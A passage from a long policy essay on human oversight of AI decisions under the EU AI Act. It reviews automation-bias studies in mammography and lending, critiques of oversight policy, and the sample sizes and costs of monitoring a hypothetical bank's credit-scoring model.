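| Overseers | Outputs that were wrong | Catch rate | False override rate | Error rate above which they help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
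| The same, moderately experienced | 30% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| The same, very experienced | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Sossavi and colleagues, second readers | 25% | 47.8% | 5.2% | 10% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car buyers | 25% | 40.0% | 30.1% | 43% |

Every group caught fewer than half of the errors. Only the very experienced radiologists and the second readers did better than if they had accepted every output, and the very experienced radiologists did so by about one percentage point. Any of these groups would introduce more errors than it corrected if it kept the same rates while overseeing a system that was wrong 5% of the time.

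But these rates would probably be different in practice. Sossavi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates for ordinary screening, because a sample with so many cancers may make readers more vigilant. Their figures also combine results for human and AI first readers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly notes that the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measures how people respond to supposed AI advice with a high error rate, not how they work with a real product. Some of the false overrides in that experiment may also be mild, since two radiologists can reasonably differ by one step on the scale.

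In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with AI six weeks later. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers alone, but only 39% with the AI. Many readers therefore had the skill to catch the AI's error but did not use it when the AI showed nothing suspicious.

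The readers also became better at dismissing the AI's false alarms, correctly clearing 21% of those healthy cases alone and 39% with the AI. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did so with the AI, which had scored its own marks there 10 to 35 out of 100. But both changes could also mean that the readers simply called back fewer women for more tests the second time. No group read the cases twice without AI, so some of the fall from 71% to 39% may not be due to the AI.

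Experienced overseers can be less easily misled by a wrong output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulging blood vessels, in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. Their result is more encouraging than the mammography result, though each figure comes from only 30 readings.

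### Overseers who trust the system too little

Besides automation bias, overseers can fail by rejecting correct outputs. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. They still had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when the first reading came from the AI, after adjustment for whether that reading was correct. Telling them that the first reader was an AI raised the study's correction rate, which is calculated differently from the catch rate above, from 13.6% to 19.1%. The readers had received a summary of the system's accuracy and common mistakes beforehand, so their scepticism was probably well informed.

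Panels also overrule correct AI outputs. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes women with cancer whom the AI had flagged for recall but human arbitrators decided not to recall. In around half of these cases, the AI had marked the right spot. The women were diagnosed only later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

The largest experiment on lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), also found more distrust than blind trust. The researchers, mainly from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and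 nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for money. In the banking version, each had received a small loan, which tripled in value, and had then decided how much to repay. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of the people they chose had repaid, so they had a reason to choose well.

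Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. But they followed neither system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation.

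Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs well, rather than automation bias. The overseers overrode the AI often enough to lose money, but not in the cases where an override would have prevented discrimination. The experiment does not show how often overseers caught wrong outputs, because it measured how gender and nationality influenced choices overall and did not classify individual recommendations as right or wrong.

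A recommendation can be a good prediction and still be one that the overseer ought to reject. In the banking version of the study, the discriminatory model was more accurate than the fair one, at 91.7% against 84.5%, although the researchers did not test either on a separate set of applicants. In follow-up interviews with 13 professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that rewards loan officers only for repayment should not expect them to notice when an accurate recommendation is discriminatory.

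### Joint performance

Other studies measure how well people and AI decide together, but not who corrected whom. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the loan officers do.

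The result depended on who was better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding a person made things worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, in which the AI was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
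| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, staff may struggle to oversee a system that their organisation bought because it outperforms them.

The combined accuracy of people and AI reveals little about how many of the AI's errors people catch. On the hotel reviews, accuracy was four percentage points lower with human review than with the AI alone. People could have caught 10% of the AI's errors and overturned 9% of its right answers, or caught 60% and overturned 28%. Reviewers would need to catch more errors in the first case and overturn fewer right answers in the second. The bird result is more informative because accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so people must have caught at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overturned a right answer.

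Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on generative AI, with an update in October 2026. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the human checks were small. The earlier analysis is closer to the bank's case, because the newer one excludes simple predictive models.

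Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they caution that this does not prove the division caused the improvement. The net-gain condition suggests why it might help. Suppose the bank could identify 4,000 applications that contain 800 of the year's 2,000 wrong recommendations, perhaps because the applicants have unusual incomes. Officers with the same 60% catch rate and 5% false override rate would correct 480 errors in this group and introduce 160 new ones. If they left the other recommendations unchanged, total errors would fall from 2,000 to 1,680, whereas reviewing every application in the same way raised them to 2,700. The officers would still have to decide on every application, but they would need stronger grounds to override a recommendation outside the selected group.

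### The Swedish mammography trial

The most favourable evidence for combining people and AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening. The trial assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups (epocrates).

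The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It is better evidence than a laboratory experiment on whether AI improves screening, because the radiologists were treating real patients and cancers were as rare as they normally are. But it does not measure how often the radiologists caught the AI's wrong outputs. Measuring what human oversight adds would have required a third group in which the AI decided alone.

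The overall figures also do not separate out the cases where the AI was wrong. A cancer that the AI missed and a radiologist found counts as detected, like one that both found. The radiologists could have failed to catch most of the AI's errors and still performed better with it than without it, as long as it pointed them to enough cancers they would otherwise have overlooked.

Besides giving advice, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Some of the gain may come from this allocation of radiologists' attention and some from the AI's marks on the images. The trial therefore supports a well-designed division of work and is compatible with the low catch rates that Taib and colleagues found.

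### Why overseers miss errors

Psychologists explain automation bias mainly by where people direct their attention, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A mark on an image or a high score draws the overseer's attention to one place and away from others. Taib and colleagues found a small sign of this with eye-tracking cameras. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers using it fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. A loan officer who sees a reassuring score of 3% might likewise skim the payslips that would have revealed the misread income. The officer also has other work, such as talking to the applicant, and can easily skip checking a score that looks settled.

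Rare errors are harder to find than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that people reading medical images are more likely to miss a disease when it is less common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises earlier research which found that accurate computer aids reduce this effect, but inaccurate ones lead people to miss even more cancers.

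If the bank has 20 loan officers, each handles about eight applications a day. At a 5% error rate, an officer sees one wrong recommendation every two and a half working days, and at 1%, one every two and a half weeks. Participants in most of the experiments above saw one every three or four cases, so officers who do this work for years could well catch a smaller share of them.

The evidence on time pressure is thinner, because these experiments varied the advice and not the time available. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* lists workload and task complexity among the causes of automation bias, and suggests that experts could examine decision time stamps for signs of inattention. Checking an output usually takes longer than accepting it, so a bank that sets a target of five minutes per file in effect limits how much its officers will check. More warnings don't necessarily help. AuntMinnie reports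 that readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

Trust is the hardest cause to remove, because an accurate system deserves it. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, and few overseers can match that by checking. Bauer (2026), the founder of a compliance firm, assumes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of AI liability, that the ability to oversee decays precisely when the system is good. Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and ten were apparently enough. A bank's officers might see thousands of correct suggestions before the model drifts, and their trust would then reflect how the model used to perform.

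Better explanations of each output are an obvious remedy, but in most of the experiments on them they did not raise the catch rate.

### Whether the law should rely on overseers at all

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues from this kind of evidence that such policies can do harm, because people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them, yet their apparent control makes flawed or controversial algorithms seem safe to use. An agency can then point to the official who signs each decision instead of having to defend an unreliable system.

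Green would therefore shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review and reject the plan. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, similarly concluded that human overseers should be used only where they have proved effective in preventing harm in the given case.

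In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what it did, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they suddenly faced.

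A loan officer could also be blamed for a system's error. If the bank's system misreads an applicant's income and the officer approves the loan, the officer's name is on the file. An internal review might find that the officer failed to exercise oversight, even if the bank allowed five minutes per application and the system had been right in the previous 200 cases.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that its drafters anticipated part of this. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned automation bias, although Walter wrote that the Act gave no consideration to human error in supervision. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that this is a first for EU law. Article 14 also calls for proportionate measures, so a provider need not rely on one official to check everything and can add a second reader or restrict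 what the system does. The Act's rules on data, testing and accuracy provide further safeguards.

The reply is weaker than it first appears, because the Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and people who are aware of the bias can still be influenced by it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes a considerable risk that providers will treat a notice as enough to meet the duty. It argues that "effectively" in Article 14(1) requires measures that reduce the bias. That reading is sensible, but no court has confirmed it. The duty also falls on the provider, although the deployer controls overseers' workload and incentives. The deployer's own duties under Article 26 only partly address those factors.

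The Act handles blame better than Elish's argument might suggest, because its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. But an employer can still discipline the loan officer, or a newspaper name a doctor. The bank could reduce the risk by recording how much time and information the officer had for each decision.

Data protection law provides another answer to Green. In its SCHUFA judgment on German credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the score was decisive, even if a person formally made the final decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that a bank can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Having a loan officer who approves whatever the score suggests would then not by itself make the process lawful.

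One can also accept the evidence and still want a person to decide. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that the Act's one-sided concern with over-reliance may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy, even if that means occasional human error. On that view, an overseer who fails the net-gain condition is not necessarily a failure of the law. But applicants and patients, not lawmakers, bear the extra errors, and they could fairly ask how many there are. Green's demand for evidence is therefore persuasive even to those who reject the rest of the argument. A provider or deployer that relies on overseers to catch wrong outputs should have to measure how many they catch and how many correct outputs they overturn.

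## Monitoring performance by hand and what it costs

If the share of wrong recommendations at the invented bank rose from 5% to 8%, each loan officer would see a wrong one every day and a half instead of every two and a half days. Hardly any officer would notice. To detect the change, the bank has to pool cases from all its officers, re-examine a sample and compare the error rate with that of an earlier sample.

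The AI Act requires providers to monitor performance but does not specify how. The Spanish agency AESIA describes a procedure in another of its non-binding guides, which covers post-market monitoring and was last revised in December 2025. The guide quotes Article 72 as it stood before the 2026 amendment, but its practical advice does not depend on the old wording.

### Choosing metrics and subgroups

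AESIA advises providers to start from their risk assessment and choose indicators for the risks it identifies. An indicator is a figure with an acceptable range and a known consequence if it leaves that range. For example, a blood sugar reading of 115 mg/dL becomes an indicator for an insulin pump once the provider has set a normal range of 70 to 99 and decided that a higher reading calls for a closer look at the patient. The guide's examples include:

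| Indicator | Example value | Example of an acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions per minute | 1,567 | 200 to 22,000 |
| Average time per prediction | 0.65 seconds | 0.2 to 2.5 seconds |
| Predictions requested per user per day | 50 | 0 to 1,000 |
| Error rate | 3% | 0% to 10% |
| Recall (share of actual positive cases that the system finds) | 90% | 80% to 100% |

The logs show the speed and volume of predictions, which reveal abrupt faults, such as an insulin pump that jumps from 45 predictions a minute to 3,640, but not whether the predictions are right. The guide notes that error rates are often unavailable in real time, and leaves people to measure them in periodic evaluations.

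The ranges are only examples, and a provider that copied them could miss a serious decline. With a tolerance of 0% to 10%, the bank's error rate could double from 5% without raising an alarm. The bank should base its limit on its own starting error rate and the smallest rise it would want to act on.

One metric is rarely enough. AESIA gives the example of a promotion system that is right about 96 of every 100 employees it recommends, and notes that this figure doesn't count mistakes about the employees it passed over. The bank likewise needs separate figures for wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

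The bank also has to decide whether to count the system's errors or the errors in final decisions. If it counts errors in final decisions, the officers' corrections hide most of any change in the system's error rate. Suppose officers catch 60% of the system's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct recommendations. Then 6.75% of final decisions are wrong when the system errs in 5% of cases, and 7.8% are wrong when it errs in 8%. The system's error rate has risen by three percentage points, but the final error rate has risen by only about one, and the bank would need nearly ten times as many files to detect the change. Reviewers should therefore judge the system's recommendation and record the final decision separately.

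An average can also stay level while results for one group get worse, so the bank needs to choose subgroups to track, such as self-employed applicants or people who apply through a comparison website. It should choose them before seeing any results, because anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that looks bad by chance.

### Keeping logs, drawing a sample and re-examining it

For each application, the bank should log the inputs as the system received them, the score, the recommendation, the model version, the officer's decision and the reason for any override. The inputs matter most for re-examining a decision, because a reviewer can spot a misread income only by comparing the logged figure with the payslip.

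Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that AI systems often produce too many outputs for people to evaluate each one, so oversight has to rely on representative samples. In their view, human oversight helps only with problems that systematically cause bad outcomes, and only if someone detects the pattern.

At the bank, a representative sample means a random draw from all of the quarter's roughly 10,000 applications, including refusals. Complaints are a poor substitute because people the bank wrongly refused will complain more often than people it wrongly lent to. Cases that officers overrode are also a poor substitute because they leave out every error the officers missed.

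The reviewers should not be the officers who decided the cases. They should assess each file from the original documents before they see the score, the recommendation or the officer's decision, because any of these could sway them.

For systems whose accuracy is hard to measure, AESIA recommends a control sample. In its example, a company leaves some employees out of the automated promotion process, has its human resources team assess them without the system, and compares the team's decisions with what the system would have decided. The company can then check the system without waiting years to see how the promoted employees perform. But the check measures agreement with the team, which may be wrong. The bank avoids part of this problem because it counts only mistakes that the file reveals.

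### How many files the reviewers need

Suppose the bank wants to know when the share of wrong recommendations has risen from 5% to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the share has reached 8%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of files is approximately:

*n* = ((1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

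Here *p*₀ is the old share and *p*₁ the new one. The constants are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The result is 383 files, and the bank would raise the alarm if 27 or more of them were wrong.

If each file takes 10 minutes, one check takes 64 hours and costs about €3,200 at €50 an hour. Four checks a year would take 255 hours and cost about €12,800. A rise in the error rate could cost far more. An increase of three percentage points would add 1,200 wrong recommendations a year, and officers who catch 60% of them would miss 480. If each of these costs the bank €3,000, the total is about €1.4 million a year.

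Smaller rises and rarer errors require more files:

| Rise to detect | Files | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 8% | 383 | 64 | €3,200 |
| 5% to 6% | 3,118 | 520 | €26,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 793 | 132 | €6,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 8,000 | 1,340 | €67,000 |

The last row supports a warning by Kretschmer and colleagues that rare but unacceptable outcomes are difficult to detect even in a representative sample. They add that oversight may work well only when experts do it, and that their time is expensive. A hospital that paid specialist doctors to re-examine 8,000 scans would spend far more than €67,000.

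The number of files a deployer has to re-examine hardly depends on how many cases the system handles, which puts small deployers at a disadvantage. A lender with 400 applications a year would have to re-examine nearly all of them to match the bank's 383, and wouldn't have a result until the end of the year.

The bank needs a separate sample for each subgroup it wants to check. If 10% of the applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 383 contains about 38 of them. Reviewers would expect to find two errors among those 38 at the old rate and three at the new one, a difference too small to show that the rate has changed. To run the same test on this group, the bank has to draw 383 files from self-employed applicants, which costs about another €3,200. Five subgroups would cost about €16,000 per check.

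Every extra test also adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the bank tests five subgroups, it has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. If it ran a single test every month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. It could reduce the chance to 1% per test, but each test would then need 601 files and cost about €5,000.

### Comparing the result with the right baseline

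All these figures are for reviewers who find every error. In practice reviewers miss some, for much the same reasons as the officers do. If they catch 70%, a true error rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and a true rate of 8% looks like 5.6%. The gap between the two rates is then narrower, so the bank needs to review 558 files instead of 383, at a cost of about €4,650.

Missed errors are more dangerous when the bank compares its result with the wrong baseline. Suppose the modelling team measured an error rate of 5% before launch, on test cases whose correct answers it had verified. If the true rate later rises to 8% but the reviewers report 5.6%, the system appears to perform almost as well as it did before launch. If the bank checks 383 files and sets its alarm at 27 errors, it would detect the rise only about one time in seven.

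The bank can fix this by having the same reviewers examine a first sample soon after launch, under the same conditions, and using their result as the baseline. They would report about 3.5%, so a later figure of 5.6% would show a rise of more than half. But a baseline from a sample is also uncertain. To compare two samples of equal size, the bank needs 834 files in each if the reviewers are perfect, and 1,217 if they catch 70%. A realistic check therefore takes about 200 hours and costs about €10,100, three times the first estimate. A larger baseline sample would cost more at the start but allow each later sample to be smaller.

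Reviewers can also mark correct recommendations as wrong. If they do this to 2% of correct recommendations and still catch 70% of errors, true error rates of 5% and 8% appear as 5.4% and 7.4%. The measured rates are close to the true ones because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But even with a known baseline, the bank would need 844 files to distinguish 5.4% from 7.4%.

Having two people read each file would raise the catch rate to 91% if their mistakes were independent. That assumption is optimistic, because both would tend to miss the same difficult cases. At that rate the bank would need 423 files but 846 readings, so reading 558 files once is a cheaper way to detect a change. Double reading is worth the money when the bank needs to know the actual error rate, for instance to check it against the accuracy declared in the instructions for use.

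AESIA recommends keeping a history of results, because a slow decline can go unnoticed while every result stays within the limits. Its example is a system whose accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%, against a required minimum of 98%. This is good advice if the samples are large, but in a sample of 383 files, 99.8% means about one error and 99.2% about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

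The guide also urges caution when metrics improve without any change to the system. People may have learned to supply inputs that suit the algorithm. A loan officer, for example, might discover which way of describing a job tends to lead to approval. New or hurried reviewers would also make the figures look better, because an error they miss counts as a correct recommendation.

### Escalating

Before each check, the bank should write down how it will respond to each possible result and name the person who must act. Otherwise, people who don't like the result can argue about the threshold afterwards. Naming one person matters because responsibility for monitoring tends to be shared. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI held several groups or people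 accountable for evaluating it.

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has got worse. If a rise to 8% happened in one quarter out of ten, about 64% of alarms would be real and the rest would be due to chance. The test also misses one such rise in five, so the model may have got worse even when there is no alarm.

The reviewers should then sort the errors by cause. If most of the misread incomes come from one employer's new payslip format, the bank has a data problem it can fix without changing the model. Errors spread over many kinds of applicant are harder to explain and suggest drift.

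AESIA suggests that the report include a description of the system that outsiders can follow, what the anomaly is, when it began, how many systems it affects, its impact and what staff have done so far. The guide also recommends attaching the system's settings at the time and a log extract. If the bank had bought its system, the vendor would have to work mostly from this report.

### Late and missing labels

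Reviewers can find a misread income by re-examining files, but they need labels to detect that a score of 8% now corresponds to a 12% risk, and those labels take 12 months to arrive.

By the same formula, the bank needs the outcomes of about 324 loans to distinguish a default rate of 12% from one of 8%. Collecting them costs almost nothing, because the bank records repayments anyway. But if it makes 1,000 loans a year at that score, it needs about four months to make 324 of them and another 12 to learn the outcome of the last one. The bank therefore has all the outcomes about 16 months after the change, and by then the system has scored more than 53,000 applications. In a recession, when defaults cluster, the bank would need more loans to be equally sure.

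Missed payments in the first three months are an earlier signal. If a quarter of all defaults show up by then, the bank would have to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, which takes about 1,400 loans. At 1,000 loans a year with a score of 8%, it would need almost 17 months to make that many. Tracking early missed payments therefore saves time only if the bank pools loans with many different scores, and pooling can hide a problem that affects only some of them.

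The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its repayment data may eventually show wrong approvals, as defaults, but cannot show wrong refusals. If the system became too strict with self-employed people, the bank's default rate might even fall, and a team that looked only at defaults would conclude that the model had improved.

The bank can partly fill this gap by including refused applications in the re-examined sample. This will reveal mistakes in the files but not in the model's risk estimates. The bank could also buy credit-bureau data on how refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere, although other lenders' terms differ and some applicants will not have found another lender.

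The most direct method is to lend to a random sample of people the system would refuse. If 20% of 324 such borrowers defaulted and each default cost €5,000, the bank would lose about €324,000, minus the interest the other borrowers paid. Lending rules may also forbid such loans, and a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the bank.

### How much monitoring organisations do

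Surveys of American hospitals show that many do not regularly check all their models. In the 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analyse, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI in their electronic health records evaluated or monitored at least some of it after introducing it, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% said they did not know, although the survey asked for answers from the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

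Other checks became more thorough. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, use the same survey but include hospitals whose models run outside the health record. In this larger sample, 53.3% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models after deployment. About a third (32.6%) did none of three local checks (accuracy, bias and post-deployment monitoring) on most of their models.

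These figures probably make hospitals' monitoring look better than it is. They are self-reported, only about half of the hospitals responded, and a single check of the results after launch could count as "evaluation or monitoring". The survey does not show how many hospitals re-examine a sample large enough to detect a decline.

An earlier study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, used the 2023 survey. According to MedTech Dive, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% checked accuracy on their own data and 44% checked for bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, gives the same 61% and 44%. These percentages are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 shares for "all or most models", so they probably leave out hospitals that checked only a few.

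Hospitals were more likely to check models locally if they had built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong's team suggested that others might skip thorough evaluation because of its cost, because they lack the technical capacity or financial incentive, because they underestimate the harm, or because they believe nobody requires it. The EU AI Act removes the last of these reasons for providers of high-risk systems, but the cost and the shortage of skills remain.

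The amount of AI to monitor is also growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Reviewers need longer to check a generated discharge summary than a risk score, and may disagree about what counts as an error.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes how outside researchers tested a widely used model from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was a gap between the developer's results and real use, not a decline over time,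 but a hospital would have needed local measurements to detect either one.

### Official cost estimates

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act rests on a study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts the annual cost of human oversight at €7,764 for an AI system worth €170,000:

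| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a data scientist's working time | €6,400 |
| Additional software | €500 |
| 27 hours of other staff time at €32 an hour | €864 |

The estimated cost of human oversight is about a quarter of the €29,277 that the study estimates for all five requirements it examined. According to the study, the oversight figure depends on many assumptions, because nobody knew what kind of oversight would count as meaningful or whether providers would have to redesign their systems. The hourly rate is an EU average for the information and communication sector, and stakeholders told the researchers it was too low. The study also does not separate providers from deployers, so a bank that bought its system could not tell which part of the cost it would pay.

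The largest item covers about 195 hours a year, by the study's count of working days. One realistic check of 1,217 files at the invented bank would use all of those hours. The €7,764 cannot pay for people to review every output. The bank's officers spend about 13,300 hours a year on applications, which costs roughly €667,000 at €50 an hour, although they would have to do much of that work even without an AI system.

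The study's estimate also wrongly scales with the value of the system, treating one worth €340,000 as two units with twice the compliance cost. The cost of reviewing every case depends on the number of cases, and the cost of monitoring a sample depends on how small a change the provider wants to detect. A cheap system that scores 40,000 people needs as much oversight as an expensive one that scores the same number.

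The study also lists €62,400 a year for "oversight". This is the cost of a full-time employee who maintains the company's quality management system, not the cost of human oversight.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) disputes a claim that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion. It explains that the underlying study assumed only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and that the full compliance cost applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. A bank that monitors its credit models under financial rules would therefore pay less than the full amount.

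A summary table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists a one-off cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the Act's substantive requirements, and a recurring cost of €5,000 to €8,000. The table does not break down the recurring cost by duty, but the study's figure of €7,764 for human oversight falls within that range and may be its source.

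The news article *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a more recent figure, a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs per system. This estimate is less useful here because it has no separate item for human oversight and applies to systems already under product-safety and quality-management rules. Mills expects higher additional costs for systems not already under those rules, which would include the bank's credit scoring unless the bank's existing controls under financial law could meet some of the same requirements.

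## Deciding by hand whether to retrain

Suppose reviewers at the invented bank find 31 wrong recommendations in their quarterly sample of 383 files. That is above the alarm level of 27, so the modelling team has to investigate. The team needs to know the cause before it chooses a remedy, because retraining would cost an assumed €60,000 and would not help if the errors came from chance or a fault in the data.

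### Finding the cause

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. A second sample from the same quarter costs about €3,200. If it also exceeds the limit, the probability of a real rise goes up from the earlier 64% to about 97%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 27%, and the team can reasonably wait for the next quarter's check.

A broken data feed is the next thing to rule out. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions with 37 practitioners from banks and from technology and e-commerce companies. Faulty data was the main kind of failure and came up in six of the seven discussions. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Another spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting for incoming source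 data.

Such faults often begin on a particular day, so the bank's team should compare the dates of the errors with the dates of software releases. Organisations usually have these records, but one practitioner told Leest and colleagues that nobody automatically matched them to changes in the results. Comparing errors across customer groups also helps. One team saw errors change in all its customer groups at once, with more false positives in some and more missed cases in others. This suggested an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in another system that supplied the data.

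A change in who applies can raise the overall error rate even if the model works as well as before for each kind of applicant. Suppose the bank's system misjudges 4% of employees and 14% of self-employed people. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, the overall error rate is 5%. If a comparison website raises their share to 40%, the overall rate rises to 8%, although neither group's rate has changed. The bank could see this only if it tracked the error rate for each group separately.

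New kinds of applicant don't always make a model worse. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined a fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 transactions in which 190 of the 428 input variables had shifted over time, and found that the model's performance did not consistently fall. A shift in the inputs is therefore a reason to check the model's results, but doesn't justify retraining on its own.

The relation between the data and the outcome may also have changed, as in the earlier example where 12% of borrowers with a score of 8% default after interest rates rise. In that case, the alarm would come from the repayment records, not from re-examined files. The team should then check whether risk has risen for everyone or only for some groups, because the remedy depends on it.

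The hardest cause to recognise is the system's own effect on its data. Practitioners in three of the sessions held by Leest and colleagues said their system's actions hid the outcomes they needed. If a hospital gives early care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, fewer of them return, and the predictions look too high. The same could happen at the bank if officers offered smaller loans to people with high scores, who would then default less often because their payments were lower. A model retrained on their records would give similar applicants lower scores, and officers would offer them larger loans again.

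Some teams deal with this by making predictions for a small random group without acting on them. Others told Leest and colleagues that regulation or business risk prevented them from doing this. The bank would have the same difficulty because it would have to offer some high-risk applicants loans that its officers consider too large.

### Matching the response to the cause

Retraining is only one of eight possible responses:

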